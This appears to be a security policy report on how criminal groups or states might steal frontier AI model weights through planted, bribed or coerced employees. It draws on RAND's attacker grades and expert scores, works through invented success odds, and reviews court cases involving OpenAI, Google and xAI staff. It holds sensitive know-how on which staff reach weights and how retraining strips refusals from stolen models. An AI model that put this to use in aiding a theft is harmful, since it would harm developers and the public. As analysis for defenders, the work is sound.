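# Planted and Recruited Employees as a Route to Stealing Frontier AI Model Weights

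## What model weights are and how someone becomes an insider

Once trained, the AI models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are stored as very large files of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its maker, which makes the files worth stealing. One way to steal them is through someone who works at a company that holds them. A criminal group or foreign intelligence service could place its own person in a job at a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable models) or at a cloud provider that runs the company's servers, or it could recruit someone who already works at either.

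Nobody has publicly documented a theft of this kind. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no confirmed weight theft by any route as of December 2025. The research organisation RAND (2024) did, however, count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irretrievably, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. People notice leaks because the model becomes available to everyone at once. A state that stole a model would probably keep quiet about it, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The absence of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

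### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many successive layers, and calculates a probability for each possible next word fragment, or token. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. During training, computers run the model on enormous amounts of text and adjust the weights slightly each time to improve its predictions. After training, the weights stay fixed and hold what the model has learned.

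RAND focused on weights because they are the product of all the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into training a model. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND put the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The architecture, meaning the arrangement of the calculations, is a much smaller piece of information, and a skilled person might work it out from the structure of the weights. RAND's figures date from 2024, and Bengio and colleagues now put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

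Someone with a copy of a model's weights and suitable servers can run the model. People already do this with open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights for download. *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026) reports that anyone could download the Chinese company's model and run it on their own machines. A model of that size needs a good deal of specialised hardware, which a criminal group would have to buy or rent.

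A few terabytes is a fair working figure for the size of a leading model's weights. Makers of closed models, whose weights stay private, rarely publish the number of weights (nearly the same thing as parameters), so the best guide comes from open models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the final weights of an open model with 375 billion parameters take up 758 gigabytes, about two bytes per parameter. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up between five and six terabytes at two bytes each. Developers also publish compressed versions that store each number less precisely, in one byte or half a byte. At half a byte, Kimi K3 would take up about 1.4 terabytes. RAND's estimate for GPT-4 was also "in the terabytes".

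RAND considered the weights' large size an advantage for defenders, since large files are harder to copy or move unnoticed. That is true of transfers out of the company, but large transfers inside it are routine because engineers have to load the weights onto every group of servers that runs the model.

A copy also comes without most of the protections that surround the original. Makers of closed models train them to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters on their own servers to check what users ask and what the model answers. A stolen file does not include the filters. The refusals are part of the weights, but more training can change them, just as it can change a model's performance on other tasks. *JFinBench* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with the same 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 3.5 points higher than the original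 on Japanese financial exams. Someone with a stolen copy could use the same kind of training to undo the refusals. Bengio and colleagues cite many experiments in which researchers did this to open-weight models.

Some defences survive copying. Leaving harmful material out of the training data can hold up against such retraining ten times better than protections that developers add afterwards, according to Bengio and colleagues, and OpenAI reported that deliberately retrained versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models did not reach its thresholds for high capability. But leaving out dangerous knowledge may also remove useful abilities, so a company that wants its best private model to be as capable as possible has reason not to do it. No one can recall a stolen copy, and the fixes a company makes to its hosted model do not reach it.

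### Where the weights sit and who comes near them

A model's weights are stored in several places. They begin on a training cluster, a large group of specialised chips that work as one machine, and the training software saves snapshots of them, called checkpoints, as it goes. K2-Horizon's developers published 68 checkpoints of their largest model alone. Finished weights then go to inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests. These must always be online, which, as RAND noted, limits how far a company can isolate them. Companies also use new models internally before release, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists employees and contractors with privileged access among the people who might take such a model. Many of these machines are in data centres owned by a cloud provider, so some of the people closest to the weights work for a different company.

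| Staff | Where they meet the weights | Kind of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Training clusters, internal test systems | Train models, load checkpoints to test or change them |
| Infrastructure engineers | Training clusters, storage, inference servers | Build and repair the software that stores, moves and loads weights |
| Data-centre technicians | Server halls | Handle the machines and disks, usually with no login to the model |
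| Cloud administrators | The cloud provider's control systems | Manage the machines underneath the AI company's software |
| Contractors and suppliers' staff | Any of these | Whatever the contract grants, from cleaning to system administration |

Most work with a model requires only its answers, and RAND argued that companies could give most users an interface that does not allow them to copy the weights. Far more people need to know the architecture and methods behind a model than need to read its weights. An engineer can remember these, so limits on file access do little to stop them from leaking.

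System administrators and outside staff can do serious damage as insiders, so it would be a mistake to watch only senior researchers. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists six well-known American insiders, most of them from the intelligence world. Two, Edward Snowden and Harold Martin, were contractors. A third, Terry Childs, was the network engineer who denied San Francisco administrative control over parts of its own network. Six famous cases can't establish what proportion of insiders hold such jobs.

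### Who counts as an insider

Official definitions differ on whether an "insider" is anyone with access or only someone who misuses it. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), applies the word to anyone who has or once had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, including vendors, custodians and repair staff. One of the glossary definitions from NIST, the US standards agency, is narrower and covers only people who use their authorised access in ways that those who granted it did not approve. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) reports that the UK's authority on personnel security used to reserve the word for people who exploited their access or intended to, but in 2023 widened it to everyone with access and began calling the original group "insider threats".

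A broad definition of an insider is more useful here, covering anyone with authorised access to an organisation, including contractors and suppliers' staff. Nearly all insiders are then honest, which is the central difficulty in finding the few who are not. CISA also counts carelessness as an insider threat, such as losing a storage device or opening a malicious attachment, but this report is about people who steal on purpose. People come to do this in three ways.

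A planted insider takes the job to steal or spy for others. Ana Montes, one of the six people on Pistillo and colleagues' list, had agreed to spy for Cuba before she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency.

A recruited insider is an existing employee whom outsiders persuade, pay or coerce. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support agents abroad to copy customer records.

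A self-motivated insider decides alone to take something, often when changing jobs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives the example of a Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged with taking AI trade secrets to start his own company in China; a jury has since convicted him.

Vetting before hiring can catch only the planted insider, because the other two have done nothing wrong when they are interviewed and may not intend to. A background check might turn up heavy debts or past dishonesty, which could make someone easier to recruit later, but it cannot detect a decision the candidate has not yet made. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research, includes vetting suited to jobs with access to sensitive AI among its priorities. Even if companies did this perfectly,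 employees could still turn after being hired. Controls on what staff can do, such as requiring two people to approve any copy of the weights, work the same way whatever an employee's history.

The routes also differ from the attacker's side, and RAND lists "candidate placement", bribery and extortion as separate methods. A planted candidate has to get through a competitive hiring process and then needs some luck to land a role with access to the weights. Recruiting lets the attacker choose someone who already has that access, but somebody has to approach the employee, who may report it to the security team.

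Investigators cannot always tell at first which kind of insider they have found. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in a company conference room. He has not been convicted. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the criminal complaint gives no detail of what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had taken weights, source code or customer data. On these facts, he could be any of the three kinds of insider or none of them.

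### Criminal groups and states

Martin and Mercer judge that the insiders who can do most harm are those whom a capable outside party recruits and directs, such as an organised crime group or a hostile foreign intelligence agency. For weight theft it helps to separate the two, because their aims differ. A criminal group wants money. It might sell a stolen model, demand a ransom for it or use it in fraud, and it has to recover what it spends. A state may want the model for its military, its spies or its own industry, and it can run an operation that never pays for itself. It can wait years while a new hire moves up to a job with better access. It can also pressure an employee's relatives in its own country and keep its officers out of reach of arrest. RAND warns that companies in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home will find their weights much harder to protect, since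 the attacker may also be the government they answer to.

RAND sorts attackers by capacity into five grades, from amateurs to the most capable states, and sets a matching level of protection for each. That is the right scale for deciding how strong a defence must be, but motive matters more for guessing which employee an attacker would approach and what they would offer.

North Korea fits neither description neatly. It is a state, and RAND cites estimates that put its cyber budget at $400 million to $800 million a year. But it also seeks income, as a criminal group does, by sending out IT workers who take remote jobs under false identities and whose wages help fund the government. Many of these workers are not planted insiders in the strict sense, since they take the job for the salary. However, they have accounts on their employers' systems and answer to a government that could ask them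 to steal data. Remote work has made this kind of hiring easier to attempt. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA updates insider threat guide* describes new material in CISA's guide for people who run insider threat programmes, covering how remote and hybrid work change an organisation's control over access.

Expert opinion does not settle whether a criminal group or a state, with its actual resources, could place an ordinary employee in an AI company or cloud provider, or recruit one already there, and have that person copy the weights and get them out. The 32 people RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but their answers varied widely on how feasible bribery, extortion or candidate placement would be for a given attacker, and only two of them were specialists in insider threats. Martin and Mercer write that many established practices of personnel security,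 the field that deals with the risk from trusted staff, have little empirical evidence behind them. There is no documented case to study, so most of the evidence has to come from other thefts, other industries and tests of the defences.

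## Threat models: what criminals and states would gain

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is the most detailed public analysis of who could steal a model's weights. It lists methods of attack, sorts attackers by their resources, and reports experts' judgments of which attackers could carry out which methods. This is a starting point for judging whether a criminal group or a state could bribe, threaten or place an employee. Whether either would try depends on what it could do with the weights and whether it could get something nearly as good more cheaply.

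### RAND's attacker grades and scores

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Most involve computers, for example exploiting unpatched software or tampering with a supplier's code. Five are classed as "human intelligence", which means getting information through people. RAND included a method if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully, or if experts thought it likely to emerge soon or knew of cases that had never become public.

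RAND then sorted attackers into five grades of operational capacity (OC).

| Grade | People and time | Budget for one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal hacker groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
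| OC4 | 100 people from varied professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND's category for criminal groups, OC3, also covers an insider acting alone. An insider has much less money and skill than a ten-person gang but starts with access, and RAND judged that robust protection against either requires a similar investment.

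For each vector and grade, the experts estimated the chance that one attacker would succeed against one target. Scores run from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent) in steps of 20 percentage points. The experts gave initial estimates, commented on RAND's drafts and then discussed the scores in workshops, though most commented on only a minority of the vectors. The table gives the scores for methods that involve employees, with one ordinary hacking technique for comparison.

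| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Threatening or blackmailing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing the attacker's own candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Social engineering (tricking staff into giving access) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

On these estimates, a criminal group has a good chance of bribing or threatening someone useful but a poor chance of placing its own candidate. An ordinary state operation has a roughly even chance of placing one, and a top-priority operation is likely to succeed. Tricking an honest employee is easier than bribery, threats or placement for nearly every grade of attacker, so a criminal group has little reason to start by trying to place a candidate.

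RAND attributes the difference to placement being slow and costly, but worthwhile for organisations that do it often. The attacker has to train people and make them strong candidates before they apply. Many employers select on similar criteria, so an agent prepared for one will suit others. RAND's three examples of placement all involve work for a state: Kim Philby and Marcus Klingberg, who passed secrets to the Soviet Union, and Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola engineer accused of sending confidential material to China. It gives no example of a criminal group placing an agent.

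Bribery and extortion need less preparation. Even a minor criminal can find out where someone lives and threaten them. An attacker can also talk an employee into a small breach of the rules and then threaten to report it. RAND warns that an adversary can invent an identity and a goal to suit the employee's beliefs, such as wanting the company to be more open or wanting AI progress to slow down. AI companies employ people with strong views on both questions, so someone might help a foreign intelligence service while believing they were helping a campaign group.

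### How far to trust the scores

These scores are judgements, as nobody has counted attempts and successes. RAND calls the numbers a conceptual "center of mass" because some experts answered in words or ranges. The experts also agreed less about states than about weaker attackers.

RAND's scores are for an easier task than stealing a frontier model. RAND assumes the target is an average technology company with basic, widely available security, and it counts an attack as successful if it directly helps towards the theft, even if several more steps remain. The score of 4 for bribery therefore does not mean that a gang has a 60 to 80 per cent chance of stealing a leading model's weights.

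However, RAND thinks its scores may be too low, because experts can only learn from attacks that someone discovered. Each score also covers a single attempt, and the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4-level operations a year. North Korea has got many workers hired under false identities (a later section gives the numbers), which suggests that the hiring step of placement is easier than the low scores imply.

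RAND ties its five security levels to the scores. A defence against a method is first required at the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 for that method. By that rule, a company that prepares only for criminal groups has to guard against bribed and threatened staff but not against planted ones. If the experts underrated placement, such a company would lack a defence it needs.

### What a criminal group could do with stolen weights

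Running a stolen model makes sense for a gang only if it is much better than the models the gang could get without stealing. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's combined measure of ability. The gap in hacking skills seems a little wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed by four to seven months, and earlier open models by six to ten. CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, put another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier in overall ability. A stolen copy of a leading public model would therefore give a gang a lead of perhaps four to eight months, which would shrink with every new open release.

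It is also unclear how much ordinary criminals would do with the lead. ForkLog describes a study of roughly 98,000 hacker-forum discussions of AI, posted between ChatGPT's release in 2022 and the end of 2025. The study found that AI had little effect on inexperienced fraudsters, and forum members complained about the many useless AI-written posts. It ended before AI's hacking ability improved sharply in 2026, so it is a better guide to fraudsters than to skilled hackers. Criminals who want powerful models can already buy substitutes. The security company ThreatDown has tracked a trade in models without safeguards and marketplaces that resell access to legitimate frontier models.

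A thief could gain more from a model that its developer has not released publicly. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* reports that Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview internally from late February 2026 and in April gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic feared that wider access would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws on its own. AISI counted it among the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. Companies also keep internal "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual safety filters and would need less retraining by a thief. A ransomware gang could gain a great deal from using such a model for a few months before others had access to it.

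Even here the advantage is short-lived. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, a later model in Z.ai's series, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. A recruited insider can take the newest model as soon as someone persuades them, but a planted employee may need years to get access to it. By then the model the gang wanted will be out of date, although the employee could take its successor.

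The need for computing power would hinder a criminal gang but would not by itself stop it. Even when compressed, a model with trillions of parameters has to be spread across the memory of many AI chips, and the gang would need people who can keep such a system running. RAND estimates that the running cost would be modest, but to rent the machines the gang would have to give a provider a name and a means of payment.

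Criminals who sell the weights don't need the hardware to run them, but buyers may be hard to find. Most other criminals could not run the model. A rival AI company could, but it would risk prosecution and would have to keep the secret among the engineers who worked with the files. The remaining buyers are states and companies under a state's protection, and a capable state might prefer to steal the weights itself. The weights are also hard to sell more than once, since the first buyer can pass on copies and the price then collapses.

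The only public price is for source code and internal files. In May 2026 a group calling itself TeamPCP offered what it said were five gigabytes of such material from the French company Mistral AI, asking for no more than $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Mistral confirmed that the attackers had compromised a code management system, but said that the affected data was not part of its core code and that its hosted services, user data and research environments were untouched. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* found no public evidence, at the time, that the files were genuine. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages*, a notice about a related attack on its published software, traced that incident to a developer's device. The price is weak evidence of what weights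 would fetch, because the group advertised code and five gigabytes is far too small for a leading model's weights. It does suggest that a gang holding an AI company's internal files may not expect to make much money from them.

Demanding a ransom requires neither hardware nor a buyer, so it is probably a gang's most practical way to make money from stolen weights. The gang would lose nothing by publishing the files, which makes the threat believable. However, the company cannot check whether the gang has deleted its copies, and the demand reveals the theft to the company and the police. Because models become outdated so quickly, a company might still pay to delay publication by a few months, even if it expected the weights to leak eventually.

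### Leaks and sales so far

No sale or ransom of a frontier model's weights has been publicly confirmed. The two leaks RAND mentions involved no known payment. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within days someone posted them on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024 a compressed version of a Mistral model appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, attributed the leak to an employee of an early-access customer.

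Both leaks began among people outside the company's staff whom it had allowed to hold a copy. Whoever leaked the files gave them away for free. Neither case provides much evidence about companies that keep weights on their own servers, but the Mistral leak shows why the definition of an insider has to include customers' and suppliers' employees who hold a copy.

### What a state would gain

A state does not have to make money from the weights, which is the hardest part for a criminal, and it can supply its own computing power. It would also learn things from the weights that users of the hosted model cannot see. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND note that access to weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. A state could search its private copy for inputs that make the model misbehave, then try them on organisations that rely on the original.

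How much a state would gain from stealing model weights depends on what its own industry can build. Chinese companies already make the leading open-weight models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compares published results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with those of American models. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Companies tend to choose tests that flatter their models, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at its release, lagged behind the American frontier. Either way, stealing a model that is already on sale would bring China months of progress at most. A state without a strong AI industry would benefit more from having a frontier model, but it can also download Kimi K3, so its gain from theft would be the difference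 between Kimi K3 and the stolen model.

A model that the public cannot use is the more valuable target. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* argues that companies may hold back models that greatly speed up AI research, to avoid helping competitors. That would widen the gap between internal and public models, making the internal ones more attractive to steal. A state that could run such a model on its own chips could use it to improve its own AI research, and would keep those gains after the model became outdated. This is the strongest reason to expect a state to spend years planting or recruiting an insider, and it becomes stronger as AI does more of the research.

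### Copying a model through its outputs

A company or state can get part of the benefit of a rival's model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, it sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to answer similarly. Many developers do this legitimately with their own models. RAND also lists model extraction, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct the weights from the model's answers.

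In 2024, RAND scored distillation 2 for criminal groups and ordinary state operations, and 3 for the most capable states, but marked it as likely to change fast. OffSeq's *US says Chinese firms extracted billions of tokens from frontier AI models* (2026) reports a statement by American cybersecurity and intelligence agencies that six Chinese AI companies had used distillation on a large scale since at least late 2024. Just Security, a law and policy site, describes campaigns disclosed in February 2026 that used fraudulent accounts and deliberately evaded the AI companies' defences. It adds that outsiders can hardly measure how much any campaign improved the copier's model, since the result depends partly on the copier's skill.

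Distillation requires no access beyond user accounts, but the copier needs the skill and computing power to train its own model. The result is an imperfect imitation, and the original company can make copying harder by blocking suspicious customers. A stolen file provides the whole model at once. Still, for a state whose companies can already train good models, an imitation may be enough to make a risky operation against a rival's staff less tempting. Distillation cannot copy a model that has no outside users.

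### Stealing know-how

An employee can also take algorithmic insights, the methods and design know-how behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's 2024 framework to this kind of theft. Drawing on input from 20 experts, it identifies 44 attack vectors. Six are new, including careless or disloyal former employees, spying on screens from outside a building, and elicitation, in which someone steers a friendly conversation towards secrets.

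Insights are worth stealing because they let a developer do more with the same computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. Some of the most valuable ideas are also very small. The experts thought an overheard phone call or a chat at a party could have given away the attention mechanism, which is central to modern language models.

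The experts considered human intelligence the most serious threat to insights. They rated some routes, including former employees, as feasible even for the weakest attackers, because these routes depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. These ratings are the informed opinion of only 20 participants, three of whom specialize in attacks through people.

Stolen training methods benefit different actors than stolen weights do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen weight file works immediately, while a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A criminal group has none of these and could at best sell the method to someone who does. A state with an AI industry can apply the method to every model its companies train from then on. For such a state, a planted researcher who passes on methods without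 copying any weights may be more useful than one who copies all the weights and gets caught. The first researcher doesn't need special server access or to transfer terabytes of data, and may be able to pass on the knowledge by changing jobs.

Weight theft by an employee makes most sense for an attacker that can run a large model but could not build one as good, or that wants a model its owner has not released. Criminal groups seldom fit the first description. They may want an unreleased model, but they would still have to find a way to make money from it.

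### A worked example with invented figures

Multiplying the chances that an attacker completes each step, given that all the earlier steps have succeeded, gives a rough overall chance of success. **Every percentage in this example is invented.**

| Step | Gang plants | Gang bribes | State plants | State bribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company hires the candidate, or employee agrees to help | 5% | 2% | 5% | 2% |
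| That person has, or reaches, a role with access to the weights | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| They get the weights out undetected | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| The attacker can use them or turn them into money | 25% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall chance per attempt | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 167 | 1 in 125 |

With these invented numbers, the gang does four times better per attempt by bribing an employee than by planting one, because it can choose someone who already has access. The two methods work almost equally well for the state, which can wait for a new hire to move into a better job. RAND's experts scored the methods similarly, with bribery far ahead of placement for criminal groups and no difference for the most capable states. The example can't confirm their scores, but it shows how patience alone could produce most of that pattern.

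Repeated attempts can make planting more likely to succeed than bribery. An employer that rejects an application usually thinks no more about it, whereas an employee who refuses a bribe may report it. If the gang sends 50 candidates, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one completes every step is about 1.2 per cent. If it instead approaches employees one at a time, one in five of those who refuse reports the approach, and the first report ends the campaign, the chance that someone agrees before anyone reports is about 9 per cent. After the later steps, the overall chance of success is about 0.5 per cent. The advantage of planting shrinks if the company spots one false candidate and rechecks the others.

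Planting or bribing an employee would be a bad investment for the gang. If it spent $1 million, the upper limit RAND sets for attackers in its category, the weights would need to bring in about $80 million for planting to break even and more than $200 million for bribery. A state that wants the model for its own use would not need to earn its money back.

In the table, better vetting would lower the odds only in the two planting columns, while tighter limits on copying would lower all four.

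## Court cases: employees accused of spying on or stealing from technology companies

Court cases are a better guide to insider risk than invented percentages, because prosecutors and companies that sue former staff have to set out who the employee was, what they took and how it was discovered. Few of these cases come from AI companies. The others in this section involve a chipmaker, a social network and a network equipment maker, whose staff had access to something that a state, a competitor or a blackmailer wanted.

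### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national and OpenAI engineer, is accused of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty. He joined OpenAI in July 2025 after working at Meta and then at a start-up, according to New York Times reporting quoted in Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026). The single charge against him concerns the recording, not how he got the job.

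On 18 October, prosecutors filed a memo arguing that the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's headquarters should stay in jail until his trial. According to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), the memo described his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in the kingdom. In a May 2026 WhatsApp exchange quoted in Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), the royal told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he answered "100", slang for complete agreement. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors also allege that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which the engineer's wife and infant son left the country.

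The memo does not allege that the royal, or anyone else in Saudi Arabia, told him to record meetings. Prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, to help a foreign government, or both. Governments that want an AI industry recruit engineers openly, and to outsiders a job offer that comes with a request for secrets looks much the same as one that doesn't.

The OpenAI employee allegedly took mostly recordings of conversations, and OpenAI said in October that it had no indication he had taken weights. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, reports that prosecutors have since alleged that he also uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential files. Focal News, a small local outlet, reports that investigators found dozens of recordings, at least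 one of them of a meeting with representatives of a foreign government. Some had AI-generated transcripts, which he had allegedly sorted by date and content. If this is right, he had probably been recording for some time before anyone noticed, because the recorder that OpenAI found had been in place for only about two days.

Staff found the recording device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The room had no camera, but Tucker reports that footage from elsewhere in the building showed Alfozan near the room almost a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it. OpenAI installed a camera, which filmed him entering the room on 5 October and looking behind the television.

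On the same day, he left a bag in another room. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites questions he asked a workplace productivity tool about where executives and outside partners met, and prompts about building a recorder, sent from a chatbot account linked to his wife. Most of this evidence was in OpenAI's own systems before the discovery, but it seems to have drawn little attention until staff had a reason to look for it.

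The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. He was charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His first lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character". Judge Alex Tse refused bail at first because he thought Alfozan might flee. Tse was troubled by a letter from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offering to pay the entire bond, which he compared to a blank cheque, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

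The defence then asked for a quick trial, which the court set for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Alfozan's new lawyer, David Rizk, filed for his release, stating that prosecutors had admitted to finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*). Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly assumed their investigation was over. On 24 November Tse said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," and released Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and orders to stay in Northern California.

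The next day, prosecutors asked a judge to put him back in jail, again citing his Saudi ties, and the court scheduled a hearing for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). His lawyer says he has followed every condition of his release.

Even if prosecutors prove every allegation, the case would involve the theft of plans and algorithmic insights, not model weights. But an attacker who wants the weights could still learn a good deal from executives' meetings, such as which unreleased models exist and who works on them.

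### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the chips in its AI data centres. According to evidence at his trial, he began taking files about three years later.

No one appears to have sent him to Google or asked him for the files. He began uploading them in May 2022. A few weeks later a Beijing start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer, and by the following May he had founded his own company in Shanghai, which planned to build computing systems for training AI. He also applied to a Shanghai government programme for talented professionals, saying he wanted to help China's computing infrastructure match the best in the world.

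Prosecutors used that application to support charges of economic espionage. Under American law, this offence requires only that the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or an organisation it controls. The government need not have asked for anything, so Ding's conviction does not show that he was a recruited insider.

He took more than a thousand files, according to the indictment. They described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card. The documents would have helped someone build a data centre for training models, but they contained no model weights.

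Google missed a year of uploads by its employee Ding to his personal cloud account. It first detected uploads in December 2023, when he uploaded more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He resigned within weeks, and Google learned that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investors' conference in Beijing. It then locked his laptop, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at an office in the United States while Ding was in China.

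The FBI arrested him in March 2024. His lawyer argued at trial that documents open to thousands of Google employees could not be trade secrets. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found him guilty on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison, and each theft count up to 10.

Despite the verdict, the case gives defenders reason for concern. Google is one of the world's most capable security companies and had records of the uploads, but it took 19 months from the first one to notice anything. An upload the size of a leading model would have been easier to spot, but only if someone had been monitoring the volume of data.

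### xAI, Apple and staff who changed employers

Xuechen Li was an early engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and worked on its chatbot, Grok. In a suit filed on 28 August 2025, xAI accused him of copying confidential files from his work laptop to his own systems that July, after selling several million dollars' worth of company shares and accepting a job at OpenAI.

xAI sued OpenAI separately, claiming it was behind the theft. A San Francisco judge dismissed that case in June 2026, finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to steal trade secrets, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). This was xAI's second version of the complaint, and the judge did not allow a third, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. She did not decide whether Li took anything.

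According to xAI, its staff found the copying in August 2025 while reviewing security logs, about two weeks after Li resigned. The company alleges that he confessed in meetings on 14 and 15 August and in a handwritten note, and handed over devices for it to search on 18 August. However, xAI says that on 11 August he had changed the password to an account containing downloaded files, and that it later found other accounts he had not disclosed. Bloomberg Law, which reported these details in *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, received no immediate reply from Li or OpenAI. In September 2025 the court temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

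Public accounts of the suit describe trade secrets, not weights, but the company's difficulty in getting its files back is relevant to weights. The company said that the employee had confessed, that it was talking with the employee's lawyer and that it had the devices, but it still could not be sure it had found every copy. If one of the files had been a model, a copy left in one missed account would have been enough for someone to run it.

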